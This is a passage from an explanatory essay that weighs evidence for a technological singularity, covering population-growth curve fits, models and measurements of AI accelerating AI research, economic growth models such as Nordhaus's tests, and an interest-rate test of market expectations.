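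Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used a better test. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, against the date, because 1/N falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and the extended line reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date. The line does not fit earlier history. Population grew exponentially from 10,000 BCE to about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponentially, and around 1693 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes that change to the start of industry and the use of fossil fuels.

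Yakovenko's result counts against Alexander's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was another stretch of the same curve, although Yakovenko measured population and Alexander was discussing output. It only partly supports Garfinkel, because the slower regime before 1700 also contains an N² term. Larger populations already grew faster then, and the later change was in the strength of the feedback. If history has consisted of regimes like these, the early data are of little use for predicting the date of any future acceleration. They do show that a new technology can change the pace abruptly, and AI might be such a technology.

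Yakovenko's own forecast shows how hard it is to extend the last part of a curve. The data bend away from the straight line after 2000, and he fitted a formula in which population peaks at about 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and Popular Science already puts the population at around 8.3 billion.

### Kurzweil's exponentials and Modis's ceilings

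The curve described by Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does not reach infinity on any date. His best-known graph shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the 20th century, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his data curve slightly upwards. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. Even this double exponential has a finite value at every date.

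Kurzweil's date of 2045 has a different origin from von Foerster's 2026. Kurzweil chose it because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045. If he had chosen a million times instead, the date would have been ten doublings earlier. The date also depends on treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, an assumption that a trend in hardware prices cannot justify.

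Kurzweil was more cautious about the economy. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds him reluctant in *The Singularity Is Near* to turn his ideas into numerical forecasts of economic growth, though he offered a quantitative theory in a 2001 essay. This reluctance makes his law of accelerating returns hard to test against the flat growth rates that troubled Alexander.

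Modis thinks that Kurzweil's exponentials are really S-curves, and the two are hard to tell apart early on. When a quantity that follows Sandberg's logistic equation has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, and in noisy data the curve still looks exponential. Early data therefore can't rule out Modis's view, but for the same reason he can't use them to locate the ceiling. His forecast for internet adoption got the ceiling wrong for this reason.

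Kurzweil relies on new technologies replacing old ones to keep growth going, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. Deciding between him and Modis requires knowing what limits growth and whether a replacement for the limited part is likely, which a fitted curve doesn't show. Von Foerster's critics expected food and space to limit population growth, but it slowed while both were still available because parents wanted fewer children.

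## Self-improving AI as a feedback loop that can be measured

The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a mechanism, recursive self-improvement, rather than a fitted curve. I. J. Good and later philosophers debated that mechanism qualitatively. Economists have since made the debate quantitative by asking whether research effort would grow fast enough to make up for research becoming harder. Researchers can estimate both, though so far only roughly.

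### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965, Good argued from the premises that people can build an ultraintelligent machine and that it would surpass them at activities including machine design. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The premises don't establish that an explosion would happen, because neither rules out gains that shrink too quickly to produce one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and the gains after that are 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first.

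In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in stages from human-level AI to AI above that level, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last stage depends on his proportionality thesis. Riley Harris explains in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that, under this thesis, any gain in intelligence brings at least as large a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported the thesis briefly with the example of Alan Turing, who designed the computer with a design ability only somewhat above that of the average person, who designs hardly anything important.

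Thorstad, whose 2024 paper challenges the singularity hypothesis, makes two objections to this example. First, it shows at most that the thesis holds at one level of ability, but an explosion requires it to hold at every higher level too. Second, the example treats intelligence and the ability to design things as the same, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design the first computer.

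### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that nobody has given strong enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt include the following:

- Ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.
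- AI progress depends on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any component that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest.
- Physical and financial limits bind more tightly as progress continues. Packing more transistors into the same space costs more money and energy each time.
- Better hardware produces much smaller gains in ability. Exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

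He also found a mistake in Bostrom's argument for an explosion. Design effort had grown enormously while the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months, but Bostrom claimed it had been roughly constant. Bostrom's assumption would mean that a modest boost to the designers' intelligence could set off faster and faster doubling.

Readers of Harris's summary disputed most of this in the comments. One pointed out that standard models of economic growth produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can replace most workers and money can buy more of it. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad claimed only that diminishing returns make a strong positive argument necessary, not that they are decisive. Another reader argued that developers can get around bottlenecks by substituting one input for another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms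 that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. A third asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. Those games are an easy case because a program can play millions of them cheaply and the winner is always clear, while many research ideas take an expensive experiment to test.

Over those 43 years, research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of capacity, even though ideas were becoming harder to find. If the chips had been able to do the research themselves, returns that high would have been more than enough for acceleration. They could not, and Thorstad's point about hardware and ability would still apply. But diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress accelerates, because that also depends on how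 fast research effort grows.

### The condition for acceleration

A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes this comparison exact. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let S be the quality of AI software, in the sense of how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be research effort. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

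dS/dt = S^(1−β) · L^λ

The exponent λ measures the return to more effort at any one time. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of discovery, for example because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is zero and effort stays constant, software grows exponentially. If β is 1, the same effort improves software by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

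Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so effort rises in proportion to S and can replace L in the equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · S^λ

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero. If λ/β is 1, growth is exponential. The table gives three cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

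| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for the first ten doublings | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | Infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | One doubling every year |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | Each doubling takes longer, without limit |

The accelerating case is hyperbolic growth, like von Foerster's population curve. A small change in λ can turn a runaway into a slowdown, so the result is very sensitive to measurement error. The ratio determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the runaway takes about twice as long.

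The philosopher Toby Ord derives the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) but notes that it doesn't strictly describe an intelligence explosion. S measures efficiency, so in the model the number of AI researchers keeps growing while their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on becoming smarter. That seems reasonable if smarter AI is feasible at the time, but as he says, nobody has yet properly modelled the growth of intelligence.

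The term "recursive self-improvement" also causes confusion. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without humans (METR 2026). Two METR economists who co-wrote the Cunningham paper say they avoided it as a technical term for this reason. The paper instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing.

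### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the ratio is 1. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty extends below 1. They describe their data on both research inputs and results as very imperfect.

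In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They also estimate that, if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

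The ratio may not stay at these levels, and software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought tried to account for both. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A reader on the website LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look like evidence. The objection is fair because the percentages are hardly more reliable than the guesses behind them, though the model does show which quantities matter and how they combine.

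### What could break the loop

All these estimates assume that AI can do every part of the research. Until it can, the remaining parts may limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system that relies on two processes. The compute they use adds up, so overall efficiency A obeys 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the two begin equally efficient and AI improves only the second, even an infinite improvement in A₂ merely doubles A, so progress speeds up only temporarily. Some components also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

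Experiments are a more serious constraint, because researchers have to run them on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of released models and the rest on experiments. A million extra AI researchers would have to share that supply. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

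Whether software progress alone could drive an intelligence explosion depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out such an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they can't be sure that every important discovery will show up in them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model, but it doesn't settle the question because it covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking in research and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

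There is also evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large models, so software progress could stall without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this risk with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips, however good the algorithms become. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their employers kept buying more chips. Without new chips, they might look for different algorithms, so the historical pattern doesn't prove that progress would stall.

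Training time and the need for data could also slow the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and AI researchers can't avoid that wait by reasoning alone, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. AI systems can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may need slow and costly physical experiments.

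An explosion could therefore be narrow, with AI systems becoming very good at the programming and optimisation that speed up AI research without improving nearly as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term. It would satisfy the equation but leave much of the economy largely unchanged, at least at first.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

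In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's staff had moved from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to delegating work to agents that edit entire files. Chan and colleagues repeat two of Anthropic's self-reported measurements. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI also completed 26% of the company's AI research and development under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

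OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show a similar rise in use. A chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had then gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, and presumably how much they value it, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

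The amount of code written is also a poor measure of discovery. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, but that doesn't mean Anthropic made discoveries eight times as fast. Workers' own estimates of their productivity gains are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's researchers reported about fourfold gains. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. A controlled METR study found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down.

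AI systems have mixed results on tests of research ability. In Anthropic's own comparison in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Leading systems generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. They do much worse at complex debugging, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging is a large part of research, so these failures are the sort of bottleneck Thorstad had in mind.

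### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether all this adds up to self-sustaining acceleration. They split the loop into three factors:

- the return to research, which is λ/β;
- the increase in research effort that comes from a more capable model;
- the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

Researchers have modeled self-improving AI as a loop in which more capable AI increases research effort, more effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and greater efficiency makes AI more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of these three effects multiply to more than 1. The researchers set the return to research, meaning the effect of effort on efficiency, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities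 Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, so the loop is strong enough if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive as they would be without AI, as they report, their productivity has risen by a compounded 9% for each of those points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. On these figures, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Even that is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely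 an overestimate, and staff time is only one of the inputs to research.

The return to research is a weaker part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, from 2026, in which efficiency across the entire process of building a model improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

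Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains have not yet crossed the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the Cunningham paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. There is better evidence that the gains are approaching the threshold than there is for how far they still have to go. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 data points probably understates the value of the latest ones.

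*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology. The number is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of research. The speed of AI progress would not reliably show when the number passes 1. That can happen before any acceleration is visible, just as an outbreak can begin to spread while cases are still few. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. Distinguishing these cases requires figures from inside the companies, and some of the most important are missing. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much any developer spends on running AI systems to do its research.

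## Economic growth models and market prices as tests

AI could take over most AI research and still leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Economists therefore look for the singularity in output, wages, interest rates and the share of income going to owners of capital. Their models imply particular changes in these measures, which anyone can check against the data.

### Hanson's growth modes

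Robin Hanson took the outside view, which means forecasting a case from similar past cases (its reference class) instead of from its own details. His reference class was earlier jumps in the world economy's growth rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) reports that a two-million-year series of world output fits a sequence of three "modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate.

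| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, output would double every nine to 16 days. Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days instead of years. The timing is based on output having grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one began. If output doubles every 15 years, it takes about 115 years to grow by a factor of 200.

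The estimate depends heavily on how one fits the curves. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one at between a month and four years. The table's 6.3 years is much shorter because that version treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry, with industry taking over fully only around 2020. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, but world growth has stayed near 3%, so the pure industrial mode has not appeared by the projected date.

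Hanson also has only two past transitions to learn from, and his early figures, adapted from a series by the economist Brad DeLong, rest on population estimates, as do other figures for ancient output. The evidence for a few distinct jumps is stronger than the evidence for their exact size. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, also finds rare breaks in productivity growth, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, but he finds that between them productivity rose by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. On this reading, slow growth is normal, and a new technology would have to raise the yearly increase just to keep the percentage from falling.

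### Nordhaus's model

Hanson's extrapolation doesn't identify what would cause the next jump. The Yale economist William Nordhaus started from a proposed cause, cheap computing, and asked what else a jump would require. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus argued that this does not necessarily affect overall growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people still need physical goods such as food.

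How much cheap computing matters to the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. Suppose the price of information capital, such as computers and software, halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much of it per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19% relative to spending on labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by 29%. After decades of falling prices, information capital accounts for nearly all costs at the higher elasticity and hardly any at the lower one.

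Nordhaus put this into a standard growth model:

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here Y is output, K is information capital, A is the quality of that capital and L is labour. People invest a fraction s of output, and capital wears out at the rate δ. Quality A improves at a constant rate h. There are three cases:

- If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and output becomes nearly proportional to AK. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, so the same rate of saving makes capital grow faster and faster, and the growth rate of output rises without limit.
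- If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.
- If the elasticity is below 1, growth in output per person fades to zero, because the only input that improves matters less and less.

He simulated the accelerating case with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and quality improving by 10% a year. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Hanson noted in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. No machine in the model redesigns itself. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, because even a tiny share of such a large output is worth a lot.

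An early reader objected that people have adapted to every earlier machine without becoming obsolete. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, while superintelligence would replace the intelligence that made the work human. Output per pilot doubles when an aeroplane's crew is cut from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when the last pilot is removed.

### What the tests found

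Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, they generally did the opposite, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards those goods would only have raised growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so he looked for signs of a singularity in production instead.

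His January 2017 revision has six tests of US production, using data that end between 2012 and 2015. It replaced a September 2015 draft in which, by Hanson's count, the data contradicted four of six predictions.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
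| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
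| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad surge through 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus's test for hidden gains addresses a common complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss the value of new digital products. If firms in other industries were getting far better computers than the statistics recorded, their productivity should have jumped without visible cause. Nordhaus found no such general jump.

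He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80%. Extending the recent trend in a straight line put this at about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus (2021) published the final version under the same title in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, keeping that verdict but calling it tentative. Its opening, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, puts more weight on the tests as early warnings. The tests also changed. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two that are not in the 2017 table, whether capital is becoming very cheap and whether wage growth is accelerating, and leaves out the tests of elasticity and hidden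 gains. The price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

Forum readers disagreed about how strongly these results count against a singularity before 2100. One took them as evidence against it and put the chance below 50%, but thought that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future. This reader added that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, so the recent slow decades might delay the date in a model like Roodman's by 20 to 40 years, but thought Nordhaus had relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. Neither Nordhaus's approach nor Roodman's is clearly more trustworthy. Another reader pointed out that Nordhaus built in more theoretical assumptions about production, while Roodman mostly fitted a trend in a single quantity.

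The straight-line dates are the weakest part of the paper. In Nordhaus's own model, capital grows faster as its share rises, which in turn makes the share rise faster, so a straight line probably puts the date too late. The elasticity is a deeper problem, because past data measure how well spreadsheets and industrial robots replaced workers and are a poor guide to a machine that could do any job. Nordhaus acknowledged that the elasticity need not stay constant. His tests give good evidence that no growth explosion had begun by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about what more capable AI would do.

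### Growth explosions and the task that machines cannot do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones circulated in 2017, replaces Nordhaus's two inputs with a long list of tasks that machines take over one by one. It distinguishes two types of growth explosion.

In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date. This can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady pace. Output is then Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is capital. Capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The acceleration can take decades. Suppose s is 25%, δ is 5%, and A starts at one third and rises by 2% a year. Output then grows by about 5% a year at the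 start, 14% after 35 years and 30% after 70.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time, as population does in von Foerster's formula. This requires machines to produce ideas as well as goods, and gains in research effort must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a condition that resembles the comparison of λ with β for AI research. The three economists, who did not expect literally infinite output, used the mathematics to show which assumptions lead to it and which of those assumptions might fail.

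They worried most about the assumption that machines could do every essential task. The economist William Baumol had studied a similar problem in the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, gradually shifts an economy's spending and labour towards the industries whose productivity grows most slowly.

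A small example shows how a task that never improves can stop a growth explosion. Suppose every unit of output needs two tasks in fixed proportions. At first, workers spend 90% of their hours on a task that AI makes 30% more productive each year, and 10% on a task whose productivity never rises. Total hours stay the same, and workers move between the tasks as needed.

| Year | Output | Growth over the next year | Hours spent on the task that never improves |
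|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 26% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 1.1% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.97 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

As long as machines can't do the remaining task, output can't rise above ten times its starting level, however good the AI becomes. Even so, growth averages about 20% a year over the first decade, and people living through it might reasonably think that the singularity had arrived. The long-run result depends less on how much of the economy AI can automate than on whether any essential task is left that it can't do.

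Nobody knows what the bottleneck to growth would be. Nordhaus suggested laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates. People may want a human for these tasks even if a machine could do them, and that preference could outlast any technical obstacle. He gave less weight to physical limits, because technology can reduce the resources that a task uses. The ENIAC computer of the 1940s drew about 150 kilowatts, and a modern desktop uses roughly ten trillion times less power per calculation. Growing wheat and smelting steel have not had comparable gains in efficiency.

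New tasks may also appear as machines take over the old ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this as a race between automation and the creation of work in which people have an advantage. Nordhaus thought the model left out the central feature of a singularity, because superintelligent machines would carry out the automation themselves and could outpace the creation of new tasks.

### Growth of 30% a year

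In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gives any good reason to dismiss an extreme acceleration in growth this century. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year by 2100. At 30%, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months.

Like Scott Alexander, he argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that falling fertility broke. Growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years, but AI that could replace workers would let investment produce labour as well as capital.

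A common formula for output, Y = AK^0.4 L^0.6, illustrates the effect. Doubling capital K while labour L stays fixed raises output by only 32%. If AI systems supply the labour, investment can double both, and output doubles too. The extra researchers would also improve technology A, so output would more than double. Each round would then leave proportionally more to invest in the next, and growth would speed up.

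Davidson weighed this account against the simpler expectation that growth will stay near its recent rate, and against the view that economists understand long-run growth too poorly to be confident of anything. He concluded that economic considerations don't justify dismissing explosive growth. This refutes the claim that economic theory makes such growth impossible, but it doesn't show that suitable AI will arrive.

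In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether growth would rise about tenfold if AI could broadly replace human labour. They gave three reasons to think it would: an AI workforce would bring back the increasing returns that Davidson described, it could expand far faster than a human population, and rapid automation would raise output sharply in a short time. They also considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation.

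The two reviewers judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but did not think high confidence in explosive growth was justified. They were more concerned about regulation than about most other objections. Governments have a reason to permit AI, because a country that restricts it falls behind those that don't, but they have held back other profitable technologies, such as nuclear power. Economic theory offers little help in predicting what they would do about AI. Davidson and the reviewers asked different questions, but they all treat explosive growth as a serious possibility that depends on AI being able to do nearly everything people do.

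Economic growth may slow without AI. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with a baseline in which population shrinks and fewer people come up with ideas. He cites a calculation by Charles Jones that growth would fall to zero within 85 to 250 years if population declined by 1% a year. AI systems doing research might then only make up for the missing human researchers. Naudé considers the singularity science fiction for now, but complains that economists have left the subject to philosophers.

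More recent models disagree mainly about how quickly growth will accelerate. GATE, which researchers at Epoch AI released in 2025, links investment in computing to automation and growth. Its standard simulations produce growth far above historical rates well before machines can do every task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calibrated a model of tasks to the history of automation in the United States and found a much slower acceleration. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit overall growth. This result depends on the assumption that AI will spread through tasks in roughly the way earlier machines did, which believers in a singularity dispute.

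Economists also disagree about who would receive the extra income. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that labour's share of income will fall to zero, as in Nordhaus's accelerating case, and that only a global tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) responds that this argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

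### How much growth would count as evidence

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, which the Federal Reserve then treated as the limit, and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising. The Foundation for American Innovation compared this prediction with actual growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

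Kurzweil answers that output statistics leave out most of the value of digital goods. For example, valuing the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage gives a benefit of $287 billion, far more than Facebook's American revenue. He has a point, since a free service can make people better off without adding much to measured output. But this defence makes his forecast much harder to test, because almost any disappointing output figure would be compatible with it. Growth in free services would also raise less tax revenue than growth in measured output, since governments can't easily tax a benefit that nobody pays for.

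The foundation then asked what future growth would be surprising. It fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly American growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of outcomes if nothing fundamental changed. Annualized growth of 10% in a quarter would fall well outside that range, but 5% would not. An OpenAI employee's forecast of growth above 5% in 2027 could therefore come true without being evidence of a singularity. Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years, would be evidence of one if it came true. The range is wide because the sample is short and includes the rebound from the pandemic, so a long run of quarters at 5% or 6% would deserve more attention than any one of them would under this test.

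### The interest-rate test

Growth statistics can show an explosion in economic growth only after it has started. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 that bond markets could show it coming decades earlier, because people who expect either abundance or extinction have less reason to save, and less saving raises interest rates.

Someone who expects to be 14 times richer in ten years, as 30% annual growth implies, gains little from putting money aside now. Someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. In both cases people would want to spend more and lend less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest. In its simplest form the relationship is

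real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience is how much more people value a benefit now than the same benefit a year later. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. If γ is 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much. The table uses 1% for impatience and 1 for γ.

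| What people expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% | 1 + 2 | 3% |
| Growth of 30% | 1 + 30 | 31% |
| Growth of 2% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 2 + 10 | 13% |

When the three economists first published the argument, the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was only about 1.5%, far below 13% or 31%. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, whether good or bad, within the next few decades. In later work they used data from many countries to show that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports the argument's central premise.

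Bonds suit this test better than shares. Investors who expect abundance forecast higher company profits but also discount them at a higher interest rate, and extinction would make shares worthless. An AI company's share price can also rise because investors expect it to beat its rivals, even if their outlook for the world hasn't changed.

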